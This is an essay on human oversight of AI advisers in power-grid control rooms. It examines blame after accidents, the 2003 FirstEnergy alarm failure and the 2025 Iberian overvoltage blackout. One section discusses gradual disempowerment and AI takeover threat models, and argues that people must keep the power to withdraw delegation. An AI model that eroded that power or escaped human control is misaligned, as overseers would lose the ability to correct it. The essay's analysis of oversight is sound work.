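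Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the vehicle's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The safety driver had been looking down and, according to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

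Operators don't always take the blame. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators couldn't see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, investigators had spent months on it and traced the fault to the manufacturer. An operator seems more likely to be blamed when an accident is public immediately and the operator appears to have been able to prevent it. An outage in Harbour would meet both conditions if a screen showed that an operator had clicked "approve".

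Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) extends the criticism from accidents to the law. Many policies let governments use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. If people can't oversee it as intended, such a policy reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without addressing the concerns that prompted it. Htin adds that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. Social workers who use predictive software already face a version of this problem. They can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing the software's bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

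The operator on the freezing evening is in the same position. If the operator approves the recommendation, they become the person who cut off Harbour. If they refuse, they leave both districts without power, against the advice of a system everyone knows to be right. But the operator didn't choose to count person-hours, buy the adviser or decide against building another line.

Here it is more useful to trace responsibility back to the people who made the important choices than to make sure that the operator passes the five-part test of real authority. Applying that test is the usual remedy, and it makes sense when the operator may know better than the adviser, but here it would mostly let the operator replace the approved rule with a personal preference. To trace responsibility, Lazar calls for an audit trail that shows who made a decision and who authorised them to make it, all the way back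 to the public. Htin would place legal duties on the organisation that uses an AI system and on its developer, including duties to monitor the system and report failures.

Responsibility can also disappear along such a trail. Elish notes that the Therac-25 became a standard example of "the problem of many hands", because so many programmers and managers contributed that it was hard to see what each had done. A TSO could avoid this by requiring a named executive to sign for the purchase and a named official to sign for the rule, both of whom would have had months to refuse. The accountability argument is still a reason to require those signatures. Under it, the operator is responsible only for what the operator controls, which with a flawless adviser may be little more than reporting faults and following the procedure.

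### Control: keeping the power to take a decision back

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without a sudden AI takeover. AI would replace human labour, then produce much of the culture people consume and do much of the work of government. As institutions depended less on people, they would stop serving people's interests, and the loss of control would become effectively irreversible.

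A load-shedding tool is a very small part of any such process. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. People might still be alive and prosperous. Delegation doesn't amount to this while people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. The argument for human control concerns those safeguards:

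1. People may have good reason to take back a decision that they have delegated, even if the adviser has made no mistakes.
2. The power to take it back can fade gradually and may then be impossible to restore.
3. Losing that power for good would be worse than the cost of keeping it.
4. Therefore people must keep the power to withdraw the delegation, however good the adviser is.

Residents should be able to withdraw their authorisation even from a perfect adviser that could foresee changes in what they want and update its own rule before anyone complained. Lazar compares authorisation to consent. People can withdraw either, and both have to be public so that others know whether they still hold. If a patient is awake, a surgeon has to ask before operating, even after correctly predicting that the patient will agree. Likewise, a correct prediction that Harbour's residents would vote for a rule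 doesn't replace the vote.

Self-determination also depends partly on understanding why one's choices are right. Lazar imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does very well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A flawless adviser is far better than an astrologer because its success isn't luck, but a public that could only follow its advice, without understanding the reasons for it, would similarly lose some self-determination.

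Critics have concentrated on the claim that people could gradually lose control and be unable to regain it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the most convincing versions depend either on AI that pursues the wrong goals or on a few people gaining most of the power. On this view, if AI serves people's interests, they can ask it for honest warnings, tax the wealth it creates and deal with problems as they appear. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance and social conflict, which have often changed the course of a technology. Jedlička still thinks that conflict over AI may itself cause some of the worst disruption.

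A flawless adviser has no wrong goals by assumption, which removes one of these dangers but not the concentration of power. Lazar observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS, a secret tool that informs detention decisions in US courts, can influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by changing how the software treats fairness. Before such tools, nobody could do that except through legislatures and courts. A vendor that supplied every TSO on a continent could likewise change who loses electricity in an emergency, even though the adviser still predicted perfectly and did exactly what its owner wanted.

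People also disagree about whether good AI advice would help them act together. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a defender of the original paper argues that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might fail to solve some collective problems. If several communities in an arms race each had an excellent AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace or find cleverer ways to make binding threats, and the defender isn't certain which. Grid companies are mostly regulated monopolies, so they face less of this competitive pressure than armies do.

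Jedlička's point about resistance is a valid criticism of the scenarios, but resistance can succeed only if people have the means to act. Harbour's residents could persuade a government to remove the adviser, then find that no other software works with the control room and no remaining operator can choose which customers to cut off. Irreversible loss of control over a whole society remains speculative, but a local loss requires only retirements, cancelled exercises and a contract with a single supplier.

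*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* warns that refusing to hand over control to an AI that is both aligned and more capable could be a grave mistake, and compares human decision-making with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This objection is strong against requiring human approval for each action. Suppose a TSO faces twenty emergencies a year like the one in Harbour and Hill, and its operators wrongly refuse one recommendation in twenty. On average, a second district loses power unnecessarily once a year. Someone there who depends on a breathing machine could reasonably question the need for the approval step.

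Keeping the power to withdraw a delegation costs money that could save lives elsewhere, because the TSO has to train people, hold exercises, keep a second system ready and insist on contracts that let it change the rule or the supplier. But it doesn't require anyone to overrule good advice during an emergency. How much is worth spending depends on how likely people are to need the power and how bad it would be to lack it.

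It also relies partly on doubts that the thought experiment rules out. In practice, the main reason to keep a way to take back control is that an adviser may have an undiscovered fault. That reason would disappear if everyone knew that the adviser was flawless, would remain so and would return control whenever asked. But people could still change their minds about what they want from it. A year after the outage, Harbour's residents might convince the regulator to stop counting person-hours and make the districts take turns. The TSO would then need to be able to make the adviser follow the new rule, or run the grid without it.

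## When operators cannot see the problem: the alarm failure of 2003

Even a flawless adviser needs correct data, and so does the person who decides whether to accept its advice. On 14 August 2003, the alarms failed at FirstEnergy, a utility that ran much of the grid in northern Ohio, and its operators didn't realise for almost an hour and a half. Soon after 16:00, a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It affected about 50 million people, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

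The operators had all the formal authority they needed. Industry rules gave them both the right and the duty to redispatch power stations and cut off customers in an emergency, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). They did neither, because for most of the afternoon they didn't know there was an emergency. The case is therefore a good way to examine accurate information, the first part of the five-part test of real authority.

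### The afternoon by the clock

Control room operators at both FirstEnergy and the Midwest ISO (MISO) had trouble seeing the grid that day. MISO was the regional coordinator that was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's area and warn of problems.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator produces a result with too large an error |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a large generating unit near Cleveland, shuts down |
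| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility American Electric Power (AEP) calls FirstEnergy about a line that briefly disconnected |
| 14:41 | The server running FirstEnergy's alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses its first major line, Harding–Chamberlin |
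| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again |
| 15:32 | FirstEnergy loses a second major line, Hanna–Juniper |
| 15:36 | MISO calls about a possible overload |
| 15:41 | FirstEnergy loses a third major line, Star–South Canton |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells support staff that the computers aren't updating |
| 16:04 | MISO's analysis tools are fully back in automatic operation |
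| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 500 generating units have shut down |

MISO's trouble began when its model treated an out-of-service line as working. An analyst switched off the estimator's automatic runs to fix this, got a good result at 13:00, forgot to switch the runs back on and went to lunch. When colleagues noticed at about 14:40, the estimator failed again, this time because nobody had entered the Stuart–Atlanta line's outage. An engineer suspected that line at 15:09, but a MISO operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. MISO staff settled the matter at about 15:30 by calling PJM, the coordinator responsible for the line.

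Losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, but it left MISO unable to calculate what would happen if FirstEnergy lost another line. Until 15:05, that calculation would have shown that the grid could survive any one of more than 800 possible failures. After the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion, although no line was yet overloaded.

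### Why silence looked like normality

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. It never finished, so new readings piled up until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. At 14:41 the main server failed, and the energy management system (EMS) moved its programs to a backup, as designed. But the alarm software was still stalled when the EMS moved it, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

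Most of the EMS kept working. It collected correct readings and sent them to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked any line by opening the right screen, but they had no reason to. A list with no new alarms looks the same whether the grid is quiet or the alarm software has failed, and FirstEnergy had no separate alarm for a software failure.

The silence was only one of the clues. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* points out that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in that hour and a half. Several remote terminals had also stopped working, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took 59, and the pens on paper charts drew flat lines. One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14. Investigators couldn't establish whether the operator wrote it then or later, and they found no sign that the operator told anyone at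 the time.

Computer support staff received automatic messages about the failed servers but didn't tell the operators, and had no formal procedure for doing so. According to NERC, they knew at 14:54 that everything on the server had stopped, but didn't know that the alarms had failed 40 minutes earlier for a different reason. After the restart at 15:08, their diagnostics listed every expected program as running, so they thought they had solved the problem. If they had asked an operator whether alarms were arriving, they would probably have discovered the alarm failure half an hour sooner.

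When an operator finally raised the problem at 15:42, the two groups discussed restarting the entire EMS. They decided against it because the operators would have seen even less of the grid during the restart, just as conditions were becoming dangerous. A full restart early the next morning repaired the alarms.

People outside FirstEnergy's control room could see some of what its operators couldn't. AEP owned one end of the Star–South Canton line, and its equipment recorded the line disconnecting and reconnecting at 14:27. FirstEnergy's operators found no sign of this on their screens and did not pursue it. When AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its substation, a FirstEnergy operator answered that without an alarm there was no problem. A minute later, misled by FirstEnergy's broken alarm system, AEP dismissed its own correct record as a "fluke".

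FirstEnergy's operators received more calls from 15:35. The Perry nuclear plant reported disturbances three times and warned at 15:46 that it might soon have to disconnect. A tree-trimming crew reported a fault but named the wrong line, and the operators could see power flowing on that line. By 15:56 the operators had recognised that their computers were faulty and some of their lines were out, but they still believed that the main trouble lay elsewhere and that AEP must have lost major equipment.

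The operators therefore had independent information, but it arrived in fragments, some of it vague or wrong, and it contradicted a system they used all day. They also didn't pool it, which the Task Force considers the most critical reason they took so long to piece it together. Some operators sat across the hall from others, and each kept a handwritten log.

### What the operators could still have done

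If the operators had known at 14:14 that their alarms were dead, they could have checked the main lines by hand and asked their neighbours to watch more closely. They would probably have noticed the loss of Harding–Chamberlin soon after 15:05. The rules then gave them 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but they would have needed to act faster because Hanna–Juniper failed after 26.

The operators had few good remedies. NERC suggests they could have considered reconnecting Harding–Chamberlin, but the Task Force doubts that any of the three lost lines would have stayed connected for long, since each had already hit a tree. FirstEnergy also had too little generation available in the right places to relieve the lines by redispatch, which left load shedding around Cleveland and Akron as the remaining option.

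| When | Load to shed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15:41 | 500 to 1,000 MW | Star–South Canton might still have failed, but Sammis–Star would have held (Task Force) |
| After the loss of Star–South Canton at 15:41 | 2,000 MW | Could have halted the cascade in north-eastern Ohio (NERC) |
| After a substation failure at 15:59 | 2,500 MW | Could have halted the cascade in north-eastern Ohio (NERC) |
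| Before 16:05:57 | 1,500 MW | Sammis–Star would have held, averting the blackout (Task Force) |

The two investigations disagree about the amount, but both found that it grew through the afternoon. The deadline is also uncertain. The Task Force's modelling puts it at the loss of Sammis–Star, just before 16:06, but according to its summary, even a large cut may have been too late by 15:46. FirstEnergy's operators began to understand their situation at about 15:45, so they had at most about twenty minutes to act, and perhaps none.

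Good information might not have been enough either. To shed 1,500 MW, the operators would have had to cut about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand. The company had no automatic load shedding for this kind of emergency and could disconnect few customers by remote control. Its load-shedding plan was meant for energy shortages and relied on staff going out to switch off groups of customers in turn. Before 15:32, an operator would also have had to order the cuts while every major line was within its normal limit. Even if the alarms had worked, the operators would have lacked a workable alternative, which is the fourth part of the test.

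### Trees, planning and neighbours

NERC traces the blackout to decisions that people and organisations made or failed to make, and explicitly declines to blame it on a software bug. It treats each cause as necessary, meaning that the blackout would not have happened without it.

Overgrown trees were one such cause. The three major lines failed while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none should have disconnected. Each touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The company cleared its lines every five years, which was normal for the industry, but the Task Force's specialists concluded that normal practice wasn't good enough.

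The Task Force and NERC disagree about how much FirstEnergy's poor planning contributed to the blackout. The Task Force says one of the main causes was the company's failure to study how vulnerable Cleveland and Akron were to low voltage. NERC considers this failure a serious deficiency but says it did not start the blackout. Both agree that the company hadn't prepared its operators for emergencies. All the operators held the industry's certificate, but it covered mostly routine operation, and none had practised for an emergency on a simulator.

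PJM and MISO also had no joint procedure for a problem near their common boundary. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM to relieve the Star–South Canton line by curtailing 350 MW of scheduled power transfers between companies. Curtailment takes 30 to 60 minutes to work, but the line failed six minutes after the request. The curtailment would have made little difference anyway. AEP and PJM could see an overload and had the authority to respond, but they misunderstood what was causing it.

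The companies disagreed on what counted as an overload. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical load, for the Sammis–Star line, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. At a load of 1,200, for example, the line would have been at 92% of its limit on FirstEnergy's screens and 112% on PJM's. This may help explain why FirstEnergy couldn't confirm the overload when PJM called about it at 15:56.

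### Too many alarms, and alarms nobody believes

An operator can also miss a problem because too many alarms arrive at once. ANSI/ISA-18.2, a US standard for alarm systems in process industries such as oil refining, calls this an alarm flood and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. A grid control room can receive far more than that in a storm, when a single fault may set off messages from every device nearby.

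MISO had a version of this problem in 2003. Its EMS reported that circuit breakers on FirstEnergy's lines had opened, but its operators missed the messages. They had to look up separately which line a breaker belonged to, and sometimes search again to learn why the line mattered. MISO's contingency analysis, its check of the N-1 criterion, listed several hundred violations around 15:00. The Task Force describes that tool as effectively out of service for most of the afternoon, so some of those violations may have been false. Either way, the few that mattered would have been hard to find.

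A more recent blackout shows that alarms can fail to help operators even when there are few of them. On 13 November 2025, the utility PacifiCorp disconnected a major power line in Wyoming for planned work. Within six seconds, part of the grid had separated and collapsed, and about 250,000 customers in four states lost power. *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), a joint investigation by NERC and WECC, the western US reliability organisation, found that a tool in one control room gave no alert and that operators in another did not believe a correct warning.

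The tool that gave no warning was PacifiCorp's contingency analysis, which its operators ran before the work. It calculated a voltage of 450 kilovolts at a substation that normally runs at more than 500, low enough to count as a violation, but nobody had enabled the low-voltage alarms when the equipment entered service in 2020. The model also lacked proper limits on voltage support for 43% of the generating units, so it overestimated how much they could provide.

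RC West, the coordinator for that area, had a better warning. Its own analysis showed dangerously low voltages if the line went out of service. But its tool had failed to solve cases in the same area about 64 times in the previous two months. Each failure had raised an alarm, and each time a separate study had found nothing wrong, so the staff trusted the new warning less. They asked an engineer to check it and called PacifiCorp, but they didn't tell the company to wait. The two sides ended the call with different ideas of what would happen next, and PacifiCorp opened the line 23 minutes later.

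Sixty-four false alarms in two months is about one a day, far from a flood. On that record, the staff's doubts were also reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a run of past cases, gives (0 + 1)/(64 + 2), or about 1.5%, for the chance that the next warning is real. But ignoring a real warning could black out a region, while waiting would only delay some maintenance. With those odds, waiting is the better choice if a blackout is more than 65 times as bad as a delay, which it almost certainly is. The staff therefore had good reason to stop the work even if they were right that the warning was probably false.

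### How often control rooms lose their tools

Losing part of an EMS, as FirstEnergy did in 2003, is fairly common. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 such events between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. Companies report them voluntarily, so the true number may be higher. But North America has many control rooms, and most of these events had nothing like the effects of FirstEnergy's failure.

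The number of events doesn't measure how long control rooms went without their tools. Even a full set of repair times would leave out the period that matters most for final authority, the time before operators know their tools have failed. FirstEnergy's alarms were out of order from 14:14 until early the next morning, but the failure harmed the operators' judgement most in the first hour and a half, when they didn't know about it. After that, they could at least send staff to substations and take phone calls more seriously.

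These failures have continued. In 2025 NERC published lessons from two of them, according to Control Global's *Why won't NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?*. One began with a faulty satellite clock. In the other, a broken connection between control centres left several companies unable to monitor or control their equipment. A summary by PJM (2025) recommends more backup computers to avoid "split-brain logic", in which two computers lose contact and each runs as the primary. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (June 2026) announced another lesson, about a failover, the same kind of automatic switch to a backup that moved FirstEnergy's stalled software to a second server.

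### When the adviser depends on the same data

Suppose FirstEnergy had had an AI adviser in 2003. Whether it would have helped depends on where it got its data.

| The adviser's data source | Condition of that source on the afternoon of 14 August | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's alarm list | Frozen from 14:14 | The adviser sees no lost lines and proposes nothing |
| FirstEnergy's readings and breaker positions | Mostly correct | The adviser could detect the loss of Harding–Chamberlin soon after 15:05 |
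| A network model like MISO's | Wrong about which lines were in service | The adviser produces no result, or a misleading one |
| AEP's measurements | Correct for AEP's end of shared lines | The adviser could confirm AEP's calls but would see little of the rest of FirstEnergy's grid |

With the second source, an AI adviser might well have prevented the blackout. It could have kept comparing thousands of readings, and perhaps detected that an hour without alarms was abnormal. The events of 2003 are therefore not an argument against AI advice, but they do show that an operator's approval adds little protection against bad data if the operator relies on the same data as the adviser.

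A small calculation shows how little. Suppose that after AEP's call, an operator thinks it equally likely that the line has disconnected and that AEP is mistaken. The operator then looks at the alarm list, which is empty. A working alarm system misses 1% of disconnections, and there is a 10% chance that the system has failed without anyone noticing. If the line has disconnected, the chance of an empty list is

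0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

Ignoring false alarms, the alarm list is certain to be empty if the line is still connected, and has a 10.9% chance of being empty if the line has disconnected. An empty list therefore lowers the probability that the line has disconnected from 50% to 0.109/1.109, or about 10%, which is still easily high enough to justify a phone call to the substation.

The operator now asks the AI adviser, which also finds no sign of a problem. If the adviser uses its own measurements, which fail at the same rates but independently, the probability falls to about 1%. If it reads the same alarm list, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 10%. FirstEnergy's operators dismissed AEP's calls based only on their own screens, which showed no problem. An adviser that repeated in fluent English that nothing was wrong would probably have made the calls even easier to dismiss.

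That last step is a guess. No AI was involved in 2003, so the investigations can't show how operators would treat an AI adviser that found nothing wrong. FirstEnergy's operators also had older software and less emergency training than operators should have today, and they worked under voluntary reliability rules that have since become binding. The inference about data is firmer because it depends on how the equipment is connected rather than how people behave. If an AI's display draws on the same source as the operators' display, both will fail when that source fails.

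The adviser and the operator's own simulator may share more than live readings. Both may use the same line ratings, generator limits and list of lines in service. If Sammis–Star's rating is too high in that shared data, the adviser may recommend sending more power over the line, and the operator's simulation will show that the line can carry it. PacifiCorp's operators ran a check before they opened the line in 2025, and it passed because the model behind it was wrong. An operator who tests an AI's proposal in the same model the AI used would have no reason to refuse it, even though they could do so at any time.

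## When there is no time to decide: the Iberian blackout of 2025

FirstEnergy's operators had most of an afternoon to act in 2003 but didn't know they needed to. On 28 April 2025, operators in Spain dealt with unstable voltage for hours, but the collapse itself took less than half a minute. At 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted as long as 16 hours in some places, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

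ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid organisations and regulators to investigate the blackout. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, meaning voltage above safe limits. The blackout is a hard test of the second part of real authority, which is having enough time to decide.

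### How voltage can run away

Spain's main power lines operate at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Equipment can tolerate only a little more than that, so power plants and transformers disconnect automatically when the voltage passes a set limit.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, and reactive power is the part of the power that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar). A surplus raises the voltage, so something has to absorb it. Long power lines produce reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

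A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power and so lowers the voltage. It is either on or off, and in Spain operators switched reactors manually. Generators can do the job more smoothly by continuously adjusting how much they absorb, but Spanish rules required this only of conventional plants such as gas, nuclear and hydro. Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed, *Q*, was a fixed share of their output, *P*:

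*Q* = *P* × tan φ

where cos φ is the power factor. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives a range of 0.98 to 1 for these plants. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, the grid loses about 100 Mvar of absorption and the voltage rises, even if it was already too high.

The same thing happens when a plant disconnects because of high voltage. The reactive power it was absorbing is now surplus, the voltage rises further, and the next plant reaches its limit. Spain had very little room to stop such a chain. Its rules allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on the main grid, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, but some generators were allowed to disconnect as soon as the voltage exceeded that level.

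The rule that made wind and solar plants ignore voltage is a better explanation for the blackout than too much renewable energy, which some commentators blamed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the commentators' view. EPRI notes that almost all grids with a lot of renewable power abandoned such rules ten to twenty years ago.

### From the first swings to the collapse

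| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | The first significant voltage swings begin |
| 12:03–12:08 | Power oscillates across the Iberian grid |
| 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates between Iberia and the rest of Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | The grid loses 727 MW near Badajoz |
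| 12:33:17 | The grid begins to lose another 928 MW across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current cable to France, disconnects |

Oscillations are rhythmic swings of power across a grid, and if they grow, they can make lines and power plants disconnect. Spanish and French grid operators responded with a protocol they had agreed on beforehand. They cut exports to France and reconnected power lines inside Spain, which damped the oscillations. But each line then carried less power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when the voltage was low during the oscillations. These steps left the grid more exposed to high voltage.

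By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped, and the voltage was below 420 kV. About 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. Then large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power. Some small plants also cut their output or disconnected. The voltage climbed for almost a minute before the transformer near Granada disconnected.

Loss of synchronism means that generators in one area no longer turn in step with those elsewhere. After it began at 12:33:19, protective equipment cut the peninsula off from France within seconds, and no operator in Madrid could have kept the two grids together.

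### The time budget

A person can stop a failure only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to execute < time available

Operators had at most 22 seconds to decide, counting from the first large loss of generation, when the problem became visible, to the loss of synchronism.

Suppose an operator without an AI adviser needs the times in the second column below, and an adviser finds a remedy in three seconds, as the 2023 prototype did. The figures are invented because the panel didn't publish how long each step took.

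| Step | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Understand it and find a remedy | 180 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Judge the remedy and decide | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Execute it by hand | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 340 seconds | 163 seconds |

The adviser makes the search sixty times faster, but the whole response only about twice as fast. Even if the adviser took no time, the response would take 160 seconds. If the operator clicked "approve" without reading the proposal, detection and manual switching would still take 40 seconds, nearly double the time available.

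A TSO could automate those steps too. If software detected the problem in one second and operated the switches in two, the operator would have 16 seconds to decide. That is enough time to click, but hardly enough to compare the proposal with independent readings or consider another remedy, so the operator would have final authority in name only.

The operator also had less usable time than the full 22 seconds. For the first 19 seconds, the only large loss was the 355 MW near Granada, which a grid of Spain's size would normally survive. More than 80% of the generation in the three large losses disconnected in the last three seconds or so. An operator who waited for clear evidence of a cascade would have had almost no time left to act.

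Control-room software might not have helped much either. According to EPRI, tools that check what could go wrong next typically run every five, ten or fifteen minutes. Even a tool that runs every five minutes has only a 7% chance of starting a run within any given 22-second window. Events can also trigger some tools, but the public reports don't document which tools the Spanish control room had.

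Counting from 12:32:00, when the voltage began to rise, gives 79 seconds, still less than half of the 163 seconds in the example. A well-drilled operator might approve a familiar action in that time, but would first have to recognise that this rise was different from the earlier ones. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026), a blog post, reproduces a passage in which the panel notes that voltage in Spain was above 110% of its reference value for only 16 seconds. Europe's official incident scale counts an overvoltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

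### What people could still decide earlier

Operators had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the final rise in voltage. They used some of that time to connect shunt reactors, which helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. In hindsight, they should have connected more. But the voltage was within its limits, and if another oscillation had pulled it down, the extra reactors would have lowered it further.

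Ten minutes is enough for an AI adviser to be useful. It could have proposed a set of reactors in seconds, leaving the operators nearly all the time to judge the proposal. But it might not have proposed the right set. A tool designed only to keep voltage within its limits would have proposed no change at 12:30. It would also have had to give weight to spare capacity to absorb reactive power, and would have needed data on how much there was. According to pv magazine, the operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed from generators and what the generators supplied.

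Operators were already working quickly that morning. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. A tool that ran every five minutes would have checked the combined result about twice in that period. If an AI had proposed those 24 actions one at a time, an operator could have found each one reasonable and still missed their combined effect.

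Operators had better options earlier in the morning. Gas plants would have taken too long to start, but EPRI asks why nobody brought back fast-starting hydro plants between 11:06 and 12:32. Many of them can control voltage and help damp oscillations, and several large ones had disconnected that morning because of market prices. Even if an AI adviser had taken three seconds to suggest this, operators would have had well over an hour to decide.

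Time may not have been the only obstacle. EPRI reviewed recordings of calls between the TSO's operators and a distribution company in the south-west. The operators knew that the south was short of plants able to control voltage. They also mentioned that the market's merit order, which ranks power plants by price, was an obstacle to getting more of these plants. It isn't clear from the recordings whether they thought they were allowed to depart from that order. If they thought they weren't, they lacked the freedom to act that the fifth part of the test requires, and faster advice wouldn't have given them that freedom.

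The evening before, a generator that the TSO had chosen to help control voltage in the south-west became unavailable. The TSO didn't schedule a replacement, and according to EPRI, the number of large conventional plants controlling voltage the next day was the lowest of 2025 so far. Planners had hours to consider whether to replace the generator. They had also had a warning on 22 April, when the voltage at some points in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV.

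Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and both own plants whose performance is in dispute, so the review is not a neutral substitute for the panel's. It also relies on the panel's earlier factual report rather than the final one. Its questions about hydro plants and the grid's supply of voltage-controlling generators are reasonable, but they don't prove that different choices would have prevented the blackout.

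### Automation on both sides of the failure

Machines were already acting automatically in Spain, and some of them made the collapse worse. Letting machines act when people are too slow therefore does not necessarily solve the problem.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries. But it responds to falling frequency, and in this blackout the frequency fell because generators had disconnected after the voltage rose too high. Cutting off customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. EPRI thinks this may have made the overvoltage worse, and the panel concluded that load shedding couldn't have stopped the collapse.

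The generators' own overvoltage protection contributed to the cascade. This protection is meant to prevent equipment damage, and each device responds to conditions at its own plant. But the panel found that some plants had set it to act below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's TSO, counts at least nine incorrect disconnections. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and neither the TSO nor the local distribution companies could monitor most of them.

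These were failures of particular settings and designs, so they aren't a reason to return every action to people. The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, which is much simpler than an AI adviser. A local controller measures the voltage and connects a reactor when the voltage passes a threshold that engineers chose in advance. RTE in France already uses such controllers on about half of its equipment of this kind. Automatic switching after a fault in Sweden in 2022 was too fast for an operator to approve each action. According to EPRI, 35 devices switched in quick succession after the seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse.

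Automatic reactors still need enough capacity in the right places, and a badly designed scheme could keep switching them on and off during an oscillation. They also can't replace generators that adjust continuously. EPRG, an energy research group at Cambridge, counts only ten conventional plants that were providing this support in Spain, few of them in the south (EPRG 2026).

The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they don't show that AI control would have. An AI that followed the agreed protocol for damping oscillations would have raised the voltage just as the operators did, perhaps sooner. A better one might have detected the danger and kept more reactors connected, but nobody has published a test of such a controller on that morning's data. There is a strong case for acting without approval in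 the last 22 seconds, but the case for using a learned system rather than a simple voltage controller would need separate evidence.

### Red Eléctrica's objection

In its statement on the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) argues that none of the causes of the blackout is attributable to it. It blames the two oscillations, incorrect disconnections of generators, and power plants that controlled voltage less than the rules required. In direct reply to the criticism of the missing generator, it adds that the panel did not name its scheduling of generators for 28 April as a cause, and that every analysis had shown the grid to be within its security criteria.

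Red Eléctrica (2025) had earlier argued that the reactors worked correctly but were the wrong tool, because equipment that can only be on or off can't make up for generators that fail to adjust. In the company's simulation of the last seconds, Spain stays connected to France and in step with the rest of Europe if conventional plants meet their voltage-control obligations.

The panel also found that some conventional plants fell short. The rule was weak, because a plant complied if it met its target in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour, and it faced no financial penalty if it did worse. The final rise and collapse took less than five minutes, so it was shorter than a single sample.

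But the panel also lists the manual operation of shunt reactors, which was Red Eléctrica's job, among the factors behind the blackout. If a failure needs several conditions at once, removing any one of them may be enough to prevent it, so a simulation in which the generators perform better doesn't rule out that operating the reactors faster would also have helped.

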